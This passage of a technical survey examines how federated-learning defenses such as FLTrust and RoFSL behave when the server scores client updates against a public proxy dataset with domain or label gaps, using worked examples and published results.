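For defenses that compare directions, such as FLTrust and Zeno++, the relevant gap is between gradients. Let $p$ be the gradient of the loss on the clients' data at the current model, and let $q$ be the gradient on the proxy. A small enough step along $-q$ reduces the clients' loss if $\langle p,q\rangle > 0$. This holds whenever

$$\|q-p\| < \|p\|,$$

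meaning that the distance between the gradients is less than the length of the true one. Squaring both sides and cancelling $\|p\|^2$ gives $2\langle p,q\rangle > \|q\|^2$, which cannot be negative. The ratio of the two lengths also limits the angle. If $\|q-p\|$ is half of $\|p\|$, then $q$ lies within 30 degrees of $p$.

The condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds, because $p$ shrinks toward zero while the difference between the domains remains. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the clients' loss is $w^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and the proxy's loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, with its minimum at 1. The gradients are $w$ and $w-1$, which always differ by 1. At $w=10$ they are 10 and 9, which are nearly equal. At $w=0.5$ they are 0.5 and −0.5, which have opposite signs. At $w=0$ the model is ideal for the clients, but gradient descent on the proxy's loss would still move it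 toward 1. Like the ranking condition, this one is sufficient but not necessary. At $w=-0.5$ the gradients are −0.5 and −1.5, which agree in direction although they differ by more than the length of the true gradient.

FLTrust could make the late rounds worse. When the shared model is nearly optimal for the clients as a group, updates from non-IID clients still point in different directions and roughly cancel. FLTrust would give more weight to the clients whose updates point toward the proxy's minimum, and would use the proxy's gradient to set the length of the step. A server could limit the resulting drift toward that minimum by reducing the learning rate or stopping earlier.

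FLTrust's security theorem does not cover this case because it assumes matched root data. In the proof, Cao and colleagues bound the distance between the aggregated gradient $g$ and the true gradient $\nabla F$:

$$\|g-\nabla F\| \le 3\,\|g_0-\nabla F\| + 2\,\|\nabla F\|,$$

where $g_0$ is the server's gradient. As in the bounds for Zeno++ and SmartFL, more root examples reduce only the sampling error, which is part of the first term on the right. With a proxy, up to three times the distance between $q$ and $p$ would remain.

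The theorem gives little assurance even with matched data. It multiplies the bound on the distance from the best model in each round by

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L,$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ are the lowest and highest curvature that the proof allows the loss to have, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\Delta_2$ reflects sampling error in the root data. The proof sets $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term $\mu/L$. The first and last terms then always add up to more than 1. With $\mu/L = 0.1$ they come to about 1.10, even without any sampling error. The bound therefore grows from round to round, and the limit that Cao and colleagues state for a factor below 1 never applies. This is a weakness of the proof and not a sign that FLTrust fails, but it does mean that the case for FLTrust rests on experiments.

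Even with matched data, Yueqi Xie and colleagues found that FLTrust was unstable during training and sometimes failed on CIFAR-10, although it resisted attacks in almost all of their scenarios. They attributed these problems to random variation in the server's gradient. A public proxy would also add a systematic error.

### A worked example with a rotated proxy

An update computed on proxy data can improve the clients' model and still fail to exclude a malicious client. In this example, updates are arrows of length 1 in a plane, and 0 degrees is the direction that most improves the clients' model. Two honest clients with different data send updates at +30 and −30 degrees, and a malicious client sends one at 120 degrees. The table shows the trust score each client would receive in FLTrust. "Progress" is how far the weighted average of the three updates moves the model along the 0-degree direction.

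| Direction of the server's update | Honest, +30° | Honest, −30° | Harmful, 120° | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (matched data) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 75° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |

Rotating the proxy by up to 30 degrees does no harm here. The honest clients' scores become unequal, but the malicious client still gets zero weight. Beyond 30 degrees, the malicious client gains weight as the honest client on the far side loses it. At 75 degrees, the server gives the malicious client as much weight as one honest client and ignores the other honest client. Progress falls from 0.87 to 0.18, even though a small step along the proxy's direction would still improve the clients' model. A plain average of the three arrows, without scoring, would make progress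 of 0.41. Scoring with the proxy is therefore worse than plain averaging at 75 degrees, and slightly worse at 60.

This example is close to a worst case because all of the proxy's error lies in the plane that separates the honest updates from the harmful one. A real network has millions of parameters, and much of the error may be at right angles to every client's update. Such error lowers all the positive cosines by the same factor, which leaves FLTrust's weights unchanged. However, an attacker who has the public dataset can estimate the server's update and choose a harmful update that points partly in the same direction. The angle between the proxy's gradient and the true gradient is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

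### Measuring the gap with a classifier

The simplest way to measure how well a proxy fits before federated training starts is to train a classifier to distinguish proxy examples from client examples. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, labeled 0 and 1 respectively, and tested on examples it has not seen. A common summary is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's test error. This score runs from 0, when the error is 50% and the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when the error is zero and it separates the two datasets perfectly.

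To train the classifier in the usual way, the server needs raw client examples. It could instead send proxy examples to the clients and have them train the classifier by federated learning, but malicious clients could then corrupt the classifier too.

The score can also understate or overstate how much the domain gap matters. In the roof example, the classifier's error would be 50% even though the proxy reverses every label. A difference in image compression could make two datasets easy to separate without affecting how either ranks models. The method comes from domain adaptation, where the usual aim is to improve accuracy in a new domain, not to catch attackers.

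### Gradient subspace distance

A measure based on gradients is closer to what a direction test uses. In *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023) study how to choose public data for training with differential privacy, which formally limits how much a result can reveal about any one record. Private training adds noise to gradients, and the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Some methods reduce this noise by using public data to find the few directions that carry most of the gradient's signal. A public dataset should work well for this if its main gradient directions are close to those of the private data.

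The calculation starts with one batch of private examples and one batch of public examples, all with random labels. It runs both batches through the same model and records a gradient for each example. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gives the top $k$ directions for each batch. These span two subspaces, with angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ between them, and the distance is

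$$\text{GSD} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i}.$$

The gradient subspace distance (GSD) is zero if the public and private gradient subspaces coincide. For one private training method, Gu and colleagues prove that the part of the private gradients lying outside the public subspace is at most $\sqrt2\,s_1\,\text{GSD} + s_{k+1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_{k+1}$ are the largest and the $(k+1)$th singular values of the private gradients. Under further assumptions, including a convex loss, a larger GSD loosens the bound on the final model's loss.

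The measured results followed the same order. In one test, the private task was to read chest X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 dataset. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Public images from the same dataset had a distance of 0.15 and gave an AUC of 69.0%. Another chest X-ray collection had a distance of 0.36 and gave 66.6%. CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, had a distance of 0.55 and gave 48.8%, below the 64.9% the model reached without public data. Task2Vec, an older measure of dataset similarity, put CIFAR-100 as close to ChestX-ray14 as the other X-ray collection was.

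Public data did less harm when the researchers used them for an extra stage of pretraining. For a private dataset of skin lesions, adding this stage with another skin dataset raised the AUC only from 85.4% to 85.5%, so a public dataset from the right medical specialty can still add almost nothing. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 or chest X-rays instead lowered the AUC to 84.9%.

No single distance cutoff separates helpful public datasets from harmful ones. MNIST was 0.50 away from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, yet using MNIST as the public data raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.9%. CIFAR-100 was only slightly farther from the chest X-rays and made the X-ray model much worse. The distances are useful for comparing candidate datasets for one task on one model, but even then the nearest dataset may not be the expected one. For private CIFAR-10 data, CIFAR-100 was both closer and more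 useful than other CIFAR-10 images.

Gu and colleagues found that the ranking of the candidate datasets hardly changed during training, so a server can measure the distances once, at the start. The ranking was also mostly the same across model types, so the server can use a small network with about 30,000 parameters to measure them. There were exceptions among poor candidates. For the skin lesions, CIFAR-100 was closer than chest X-rays when measured with the small network. With a vision transformer, a much larger kind of model, the chest X-rays were closer and also gave better results.

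Gu and colleagues tested the distance on private training, not on defenses, and it leaves out information that a defense needs. It compares subspaces, which have no sign. If all the proxy's gradients point exactly opposite to the clients', they span the same line, and the distance is zero even though every cosine is −1. Because the distance is computed with random labels, it would also miss changes in the relation between inputs and labels, such as the reversed roofs. Even if the ranking of candidates is stable, the server cannot infer from it whether the best one still gives a direction that lowers the clients' loss late in training.

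The basic calculation uses gradients from actual private examples and is not itself private. Gu and colleagues consider the leak minor and use this version in their experiments. They also describe a differentially private version, but its accuracy guarantee covers only $k=1$, and the number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters.

### Private Fréchet distance

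In *Privately Customizing Prefinetuning to Better Match User Data in Federated Learning*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2023) point out that it is unclear how to apply gradient subspace distance when the private data are spread over many clients. They designed an alternative, FreD, for text in federated learning. It helps a server choose data for "prefinetuning", an extra stage of central training before training on the clients begins.

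A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding. The server calculates the mean $m_1$ and covariance $C_1$ of the embeddings of the public text, and the clients help it estimate the corresponding $m_2$ and $C_2$ for their own text. FreD treats both sets as Gaussian distributions and computes

$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part compares the averages and the second compares the spread of the embeddings.

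To protect the text, each client limits the length of its embeddings and adds random noise before sending its contribution to the mean. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, reveals only the combined result to the server. The server sends the noisy mean back, and the clients use it to compute a noisy covariance in the same way. The server can then compare the mean and covariance with those of any number of public datasets without further loss of privacy.

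In one experiment the clients held Reddit posts, and the server chose between text from the programming forum Stack Overflow and text from Wikipedia. The table gives the distances with and without privacy noise and the final model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word.

| Public text | Distance without noise | Distance with noise | Perplexity on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
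| Stack Overflow | 678 | 827 | 65.9 |
| Wikipedia | 878 | 954 | 67.3 |

FreD identified the better dataset both times. The noise raised both distances but narrowed the difference between them from about 200 to 127, so the private distance is more useful for ranking datasets than for measuring absolute fit.

A second experiment used mixtures of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia text for clients who held other Stack Overflow posts. Raising the Stack Overflow share from 10% to 100% lowered the perplexity before federated training from 56.2 to 36.9, and after it from 52.8 to 36.3. With strong privacy protection, FreD could still distinguish mixtures that differed by one percentage point. That precision matters little in practice at the top of the range, where moving from 99% to 100% improved the final perplexity by only 0.04. Federated training also corrected a little of the mismatch, a benefit that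 a defense loses when it discards an honest client's update. Training lowered perplexity by 3.4 for the 10% mixture but by only about 0.6 for the 100% mixture.

Hou and colleagues did not test FreD for defenses either, and their privacy analysis covers an adversary who sees what reaches the server, not clients who lie. A malicious client could submit false embeddings to make a convenient proxy look close. It could also skip limiting the embeddings' length, since clients do this themselves. Secure aggregation would then prevent the server from inspecting the false contribution.

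The server therefore needs trustworthy information from clients to measure how well a proxy fits, but it turned to a proxy because it lacked such information. It could ask consenting users for a sample and compute the distance between that sample and the proxy. If the sample is representative and labeled, however, about 100 examples could serve as matched root data for FLTrust, and the server would no longer need the proxy. The distances are more useful when the server can get a trusted sample but not labels for it, since neither gradient subspace distance nor FreD needs correct labels.

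## Label gap: skewed, missing and mismatched classes

A proxy can look close to the clients' data by gradient subspace distance or FreD and still differ in its classes. It may contain the clients' classes in different proportions, lack some of them, add new ones, or divide them more finely or coarsely. It may also use the same class name for something else. The server can inspect the proxy's labels, so some of these gaps are easier to find than a domain gap. But most scoring rules don't detect a label gap and still return a score for every client.

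### The same classes in different proportions

Suppose several factories train a model to find faulty parts in photographs, 95% of which show sound parts. In the public proxy, half of the parts are sound and half are faulty. One client's model classifies 98% of sound parts and 60% of faulty parts correctly, while another classifies 90% of each correctly. On the factories' data, the first model is 96% accurate and the second is 90% accurate. On the proxy, they are 79% and 90% accurate, so the ranking reverses even if sound and faulty parts look the same in both datasets. A factory that worries most about missed faults might prefer the proxy's ranking, so the server's operator first has to decide which class proportions the scores should reflect.

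The usual repair is reweighting. If $L_k$ is a model's average loss on the proxy examples of class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the share that class should have, the server replaces the plain average with

$$L = \sum_k \pi_k L_k.$$

Weighting the loss this way works for any loss-based test, and FLTrust could also use it to compute the server's update $g_0$. FedVal already scores each class separately, so class proportions affect it mainly through the extra weight it gives difficult classes and the choice of $s_2$.

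Reweighting is already common in clients' local training. In *Multi-Level Analyzation of Imbalance to Resolve Non-IID-Ness in Federated Learning*, Chung and Lee (2026) give more weight to minority classes in each client's loss and to client models trained on less skewed data. They aim to classify every class accurately, not to build a defense. A defense in which the server relied on clients to report their class counts would be vulnerable to false reports. Weighting all classes equally avoids this problem, but equal weights may not match the clients' real class proportions.

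Reweighting also makes the scores depend heavily on a few examples. If the weights $v_i$ of the individual examples add up to 1, the weighted sample is about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

equally weighted examples. Take 100 root examples in ten classes, with 60 from one class and 40 spread over the other nine. Giving every class a weight of 1/10 makes the sample worth about 49 examples. With 80 from one class, it is worth about 25. If a class has no examples at all, no choice of weights can restore it.

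### FLTrust with a skewed root dataset

Cao and colleagues measured how much skew FLTrust tolerates without reweighting. The server had 100 root examples, and 20% of the clients were malicious. They drew a chosen share of the root examples from one class and the rest evenly from the other classes. Because every root example came from the clients' pool, the experiment measures class skew without a domain gap.

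The table gives error rates on three of the six datasets. CH-MNIST has eight classes of colorectal cancer tissue images, so its lowest share is 0.125 instead of 0.1.

| Dataset and attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
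| MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CH-MNIST, no attack | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| CH-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On CIFAR-10 at a share of 0.6, the error without an attack is 0.21, only three points higher than with balanced root data. Under the adaptive attack, it rises to 0.68, about the same as the 0.69 that trimmed mean reached under this kind of attack without any server data. An operator who tested the system only with honest clients would probably accept it and miss that the defense fails under attack. On CH-MNIST, the error rises even more, from 0.13 without an attack to 0.89 with one.

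When one class makes up 80% of the root images, FLTrust fails on CIFAR-10 even if every client is honest, with an error of 0.90 against 0.16 for plain FedAvg. One possible cause is that only 20 root images remain for the other nine classes, about two per class. The server draws a batch of 64 images each round, so a typical batch has no images from about one of those classes. But the error on MNIST-0.5 was only 0.11 with the same skew, so the difficulty of the task must matter too.

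Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust's error on MNIST-0.5 stays at or below 0.08 as skew increases to a share of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the error under the adaptive attack has risen from 0.20 to 0.27 by that share. A skew limit measured on handwritten digits would therefore be too generous for harder images.

On MNIST-0.1, the IID version of the digit task, an attack designed for Krum did more damage than the adaptive attack at a share of 0.6. The error was 0.05 without an attack, 0.12 under the adaptive attack and 0.89 under the Krum attack. On MNIST-0.5, the Krum attack raised the error only to 0.12 at the same share. Cao and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so the exact breaking points are uncertain, but a server that tested only one attack could easily have missed the failure.

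Skew affected the backdoor attack differently. Up to a share of 0.8, the Scaling attack succeeded on at most 6% of triggered examples on any of the six datasets. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was zero at 0.8, but the model was useless by then, and a low backdoor rate is little evidence that a defense works unless ordinary accuracy is also good.

Reweighting might have helped at a share of 0.6, where the sample would have been equivalent to about 49 balanced examples. That is close to the 50 in the smallest balanced root dataset that Cao and colleagues tried on MNIST-0.5. At a share of 0.8, the sample would have been equivalent to only half as many.

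SmartFL's test of skewed server data had no attackers and measured skew as the ratio of the largest class to the smallest. On this scale, shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the FLTrust experiment correspond to ratios of 6, 13.5 and 36. As the ratio grew on CIFAR-10, SmartFL kept a large advantage over FedAvg, while the advantage of fine-tuning the whole model became slight. Yueqi Xie and colleagues attribute SmartFL's advantage to its restricted search. The results are good evidence that SmartFL can use skewed data to combine honest non-IID clients, but weak evidence about defense, because FLTrust with a share of 0.6 would also have looked almost normal in a test without attackers.

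### Missing classes

A proxy that lacks a class cannot reveal errors on that class, however many examples it has of the others. STL-10, the server's data in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on each of ten equally common classes, and a malicious update makes it misclassify every frog without affecting the other nine classes. True accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 80\% = 72\%$, but accuracy on a proxy without frogs stays at 80%.

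The attack could even improve the malicious client's score. If the original model's mistakes were spread evenly, it misclassified about 2.2% of the images in each other class as frogs. A model that never predicts "frog" would give those images other labels. If half of the new labels are correct, accuracy on the proxy rises to about 81%.

Conversely, the proxy can underrate an honest client with many frog images. Local training might raise that client's accuracy on frogs from 80% to 95% but lower it to 79% on every other class, because the model now predicts "frog" slightly too often. True accuracy rises to 80.6%, but accuracy on the proxy falls to 79%. A server that ranks clients by proxy accuracy would place this client below the one that ruined accuracy on frogs. If the server then removes the honest client, the shared model loses some of its best training data on frogs.

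The same thing can happen with a direction test such as FLTrust's. In a typical classifier, the last layer has one bias for each class, a number added to that class's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial b_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[y=k],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and the last term is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent therefore raises the bias of the correct class and lowers all the others. Every example in a proxy without frogs lowers the frog bias.

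If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10, the server's average step on a proxy with no frogs and nine equally common classes changes the frog bias in proportion to −1/10 and each other bias in proportion to +1/90. For a client that holds only frogs, the changes are proportional to +9/10 and −1/10. The client's bias step is exactly −9 times the server's, so the cosine between them is −1. The cosine is also −1 for a client whose data are half frogs, if the other nine classes are equally common. This opposition is guaranteed only for the ten biases. FLTrust calculates the cosine over all parameters, and features that frogs share with other animals could still make it positive.

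*BOBA*, a defense designed for clients that each hold only a few classes, offers a more general picture. If $G_k$ is the average gradient on class $k$ and $\pi_{i,k}$ is that class's share of client $i$'s data, the client's expected gradient is

$$\sum_k \pi_{i,k}\, G_k,$$

as long as examples of a class follow the same distribution at every client. The possible mixtures form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each class. *BOBA* (2022) reports that honest gradients do lie near such a simplex, and its aggregation method estimates that simplex in two stages. A proxy without frogs can give the server only mixtures of the other nine corners. Clients with mostly frogs lie near the corner that those mixtures cannot reach.

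This suggests that missing classes should do more harm when clients are non-IID. If honest clients have similar data, their updates are similar too, and it matters less which of them the server gives more weight. The results of Cao and colleagues are consistent with this. When all 100 root digits came from one class, the error without an attack was 0.34 for IID clients and 0.80 for non-IID clients.

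A test with 100 classes also suggests that IID clients can soften the effect. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran FLTrust on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions, again with 100 root examples from the training data and 20% malicious clients. They used IID clients by default on this dataset. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and its last column is the clean accuracy minus the drop that *XFED* reports for one attack.

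| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 43.1 |

Mouri and colleagues describe a share of 0.1 as giving each class an equal number of root examples. That is true for ten classes, but Purchase has 100, so an equal share is 0.01. With a share of 0.1, ten of the 100 root examples come from one class and 90 from the other 99 classes, so at least nine classes are missing. With a share of 0.9, at least 89 are missing. The first row is therefore not a balanced baseline, and the table probably understates the full harm from skew.

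Even so, the model was right on 60% of test examples when the root data lacked most of the classes and there was no attack. Accuracy declined much more gradually than on CIFAR-10, possibly because the clients were IID, though the task, model and attack also differed. As the share rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 14 points without an attack and by 22 points with one. A test without an attack would therefore have revealed a problem, but not how much worse the defense had become. Mouri and colleagues still recommend FLTrust when a server can collect a small trusted dataset, but warn that its performance is highly sensitive to the dataset's class distribution.

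The most direct fix is to add a few labeled examples of the missing class. A handful might be enough, since FedVal could stop an untargeted attack with one example per class. The examples could come from another public dataset, though this risks a domain gap within that class.

If no examples exist, the server can leave out the last layer and compute cosines only on the earlier layers, which all classes share. In the digit model that Cao and colleagues used, the last layer has 1,010 parameters, less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out removes the direct conflict over the frog bias, although the missing frogs still affect the server's gradient in the other layers. It also leaves the last layer unprotected, so a malicious client could train the earlier layers honestly and swap the last-layer weights of two classes, so that the model labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. The server would need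 another rule for that layer, such as the median, which has its own problems with non-IID clients.

### Extra, finer and coarser classes

Extra classes are the easiest gap to repair because the server can remove their images. If the proxy has monkeys and the clients' model has no "monkey" output, loss tests and FLTrust cannot use those images as labeled. An entropy filter would still run on them, but with a fixed cutoff it could remove honest clients' models because their predictions on those images are appropriately uncertain.

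When the proxy's classes are finer than the clients', the server can map several labels to one, for example by relabeling beagles and poodles as dogs. The loss and direction tests then work as usual. The new labels are correct, but the examples may not cover the whole class. A "dog" class made only of beagles and poodles is a poor test of how a client's model handles other breeds. The single-case synthetic letters in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* have a similar limitation.

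Coarser classes are harder, because the server cannot split a label without looking at the examples again. Suppose the proxy has a class "vehicle", while the clients distinguish cars from trucks. The server can still compute a loss by adding the two probabilities,

$$-\log(p_{\text{car}} + p_{\text{truck}}).$$

LFR, Zeno and SmartFL can all use this loss, but it does not detect confusion between classes in the same group. For a photo of a truck, if an honest client's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "truck" and 0.1 to "car", the loss is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. If a malicious client swaps the two labels, its model assigns 0.1 to "truck" and 0.8 to "car", and the loss is the same.

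The combined loss also gives FLTrust a less useful direction. Its gradient for the truck score is

$$p_{\text{truck}} - \frac{p_{\text{truck}}}{p_{\text{car}}+p_{\text{truck}}},$$

and the gradient for the car score has the same form. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, a gradient step raises the truck score eight times as much as the car score, whether the photograph shows a truck or a car. The server's update therefore reinforces whatever the model already believes. If an attack has taught the shared model to call cars trucks, this loss pushes it further toward the same mistake.

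Sometimes the proxy's classes can't be mapped to the task's, as when the task sorts clothes by type and the proxy sorts them by material. Loss tests then have no correct labels to use. FLTrust could give the server a separate last layer for the proxy's classes and compare only the earlier layers. But the error reaches those layers through the last one, so a new last layer with random weights would at first give them a nearly arbitrary gradient direction. The server would need to train the new layer before using the cosines. Even then, the cosines would show which updates help sort clothes by material, and those may not be the ones that help sort them by type.

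### One name with two meanings

The name "robin" refers to different birds in Europe and North America. Suppose European clients train a model on ten kinds of birds, including robins, and the server downloads American photographs with the same ten class names. The class proportions also match and every scoring rule runs normally, so the server has no obvious sign that one of the classes is wrong.

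For loss and accuracy tests, a mislabeled class can be worse than a missing one. Suppose again that an honest model is 80% accurate in each class. If it labels the proxy's American robins as thrushes, its accuracy on the proxy is only 72%. A malicious client can download the proxy and train its model to use the American meaning of "robin". That model could reach 80% on the proxy while misclassifying every European robin, so its accuracy on the clients' data would be 72%. The server would then score the malicious model above the honest one, whereas the missing frog class only kept the server from seeing the damage.

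FLTrust can tolerate some wrong labels, but honest clients with many robin photographs would still be at risk because their updates conflict most with the server's. As with a domain gap, the risk grows late in training, when the mislabeled photographs produce most of the remaining loss.

A mismatched label can be mapped to the clients' name for the same thing, or the class can be removed, which creates the problems of a missing class. Either fix requires someone to notice the mismatch. Reading the dataset's labeling instructions may reveal it, as may relabeling a sample using the clients' definitions. If every bird labeled "robin" is the wrong species, one photograph is enough to show it, but a partial mismatch is harder to find. If the clients would reject the labels on 10% of a class's examples, checking ten examples has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten examples in each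 of ten classes takes 100 labels, as many as FLTrust's entire root dataset.

The shared model's mistakes could be an easier way to detect mismatched classes. If the model consistently labels the proxy's robins as thrushes, the proxy and the clients' data may define the class differently. But a successful attack that relabels robins as thrushes would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the server would need a model it trusted before federated training began.

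### Scoring without labels

A server can avoid the problem of mismatched class names by ignoring the proxy's labels, as distillation schemes can also do. Among the defenses, Sageflow's entropy filter does this, as does the unlabeled version of SmartFL, which takes its labels from the clients' combined predictions.

Yueqi Xie and colleagues compared the labeled and unlabeled versions on CIFAR-10, with 128 matched server images, 80 honest clients and 40% of the clients taking part in each round. When most clients had images from only one or a few classes, FedAvg reached an accuracy of 33.9%, the unlabeled version 40.0% and the labeled version 53.0%. With less skewed clients, the accuracies were 68.8%, 69.9% and 70.3%. Correct labels therefore raised accuracy by 13 points in the most skewed setting and by less than half a point in the milder one. Even honest clients classify images poorly if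 they have seen few or no examples of the class, so the labels they create together can be wrong.

Validation that ignores labels is still limited to the images the server has. If the proxy contains no frogs, the clients' models are never tested on one, and a model that can no longer recognize frogs can still agree with the others on every proxy image.

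## Tests with server data from a different source

In the experiments on skewed and missing classes, the server's examples came from the clients' own benchmark. A few teams have instead given the server data from another source, which creates a real domain gap between the server's data and the clients'. The most detailed tests are in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, in which Mai and colleagues propose a defense called RoFSL.

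### How RoFSL uses the server's data

In each round, 20 randomly selected clients train the shared model and return their updates. The server then takes four steps:

1. It filters the updates using the gradient of the loss on its own data, $\nabla L_0(w)$. The angle filter keeps an update $g_i$ if its cosine with $-\nabla L_0(w)$ is at least zero. The loss filter gives each update the score $-\langle g_i,\nabla L_0(w)\rangle-\rho\|g_i\|^2$ and discards the half with the lowest scores.
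2. It takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This resists malicious updates as long as they make up less than half of the total.
3. It shortens the result to a length of 1 if it is longer, and applies it to the model.
4. It trains the model on its own data for ten steps, with the loss multiplied by a weight $\gamma$.

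RoFSL uses the score from Zeno++ but does not rescale the updates first, and its loss filter removes a fixed share of clients instead of applying a fixed threshold.

The server uses its data both to judge clients and to train the model. Mai and colleagues expect the gradient from this data to point in roughly the right direction while the model is far from its optimum, in line with the gradient condition for a proxy. In their earlier work, which had no attackers, server data from a different distribution improved training, provided the difference was small compared with the differences among the clients.

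The RoFSL experiments covered two tasks. In the first, the CIFAR-10 photographs were divided among 1,000 clients, about 50 each, and the server held 900 photographs from STL-10, 100 for each of nine classes. In the second, EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes, was divided among 450 clients, and the server held 900 images rendered from a cursive font at four sizes and five angles. Only the STL-10 test uses a public proxy, since the font images were generated.

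Training on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task, even after a search for good settings. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on EMNIST. The server's 900 images are few compared with the clients' 50,000 photographs, but nearly as many as the 20 clients selected in each round hold in total.

Half of the malicious clients reversed the sign of their update and multiplied it by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1. The other half trained with every label shifted to the next class and scaled their learning rate by a random factor between 0.1 and 2.1.

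### STL-10 photographs for CIFAR-10 clients

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in percent after 1,500 rounds. The clients' class proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, written Dir(0.3), which makes them quite uneven. A smaller parameter makes them more uneven. Every column uses the geometric median. "Training" means training on the server's data with the given weight.

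| Malicious clients | No filter or training | Training only, 0.1 | Loss filter only | Filter and training, 0.05 | Filter and training, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 65.5 | 56.6 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

With 60% malicious clients, the loss filter or server training alone leaves the model no better than guessing, but together they reach 52.9% accuracy at a weight of 0.1. That is almost 19 points below the accuracy with the same settings and no attackers, and it varied a lot, with a reported deviation of 6.8 points. A typical round has 12 malicious clients and eight honest ones, too many attackers for the geometric median to handle. If the filter removed ten of the 12, the honest clients would outnumber the remaining two.

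With 30% malicious clients, the filter alone lowers accuracy from 66.1% to 56.6%. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median can already handle this many malicious clients, while the filter also removes honest ones. But when nobody attacks, the filter removes about ten honest clients per round and lowers accuracy by only two points. Most of the loss under attack therefore probably comes from poor rankings that let malicious updates through.

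Adding server training at a weight of 0.05 to the same filter raises accuracy to 70.3%, although server training without the filter hardly helps. Mai and colleagues attribute the gain to the server acting as an honest learner in every round. Another possible reason is that the model must already do reasonably well on STL-10 photographs for damage to the model to clearly raise its loss on them. In that case, some training on the proxy would make the proxy better for scoring clients.

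The worst result for scoring with a proxy came from replacing the geometric median with a plain average and leaving out server training, which makes the loss filter work much like Zeno++. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy was 11% to 12%, close to guessing. This test is harsher than a test of Zeno++ itself, because updates are not rescaled and a single large malicious update that passes the filter can ruin the average. The result still suggests that a filter using a public proxy is not enough protection on its own.

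More server training did not always improve accuracy. With 60% malicious clients and the loss filter, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 53.6% at a weight of 0.05 to 39.3% at a weight of 1. On EMNIST, also with Dir(0.3), a weight of 0.05 gave 20.7%, while 0.2 gave 79.9%. Mai and colleagues consider weights from 0.05 to 1 effective and conclude that tuning need not be difficult. But they could measure accuracy on test data from the clients' benchmark, whereas a server that has only a proxy would have trouble telling which weight works best.

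The results also depended on how much the clients differed. With the same proxy and 60% of clients malicious, the combination at a weight of 0.1 reached 52.9% on CIFAR-10 for Dir(0.3) and 44.6% for Dir(0.1), which makes class proportions more uneven.

### When the angle filter rejects every client

The angle filter did much worse than the loss filter on CIFAR-10. With 60% malicious clients and Dir(0.3), its accuracy did not exceed 14.4% at any weight. On EMNIST, it sometimes failed even when every client was honest. The table shows EMNIST accuracy in percent for Dir(0.3).

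| Filter and malicious clients | Weight 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle filter, 0% | 85.0 | 84.3 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 82.9 |
| Angle filter, 30% | 83.7 | 81.7 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 52.7 |
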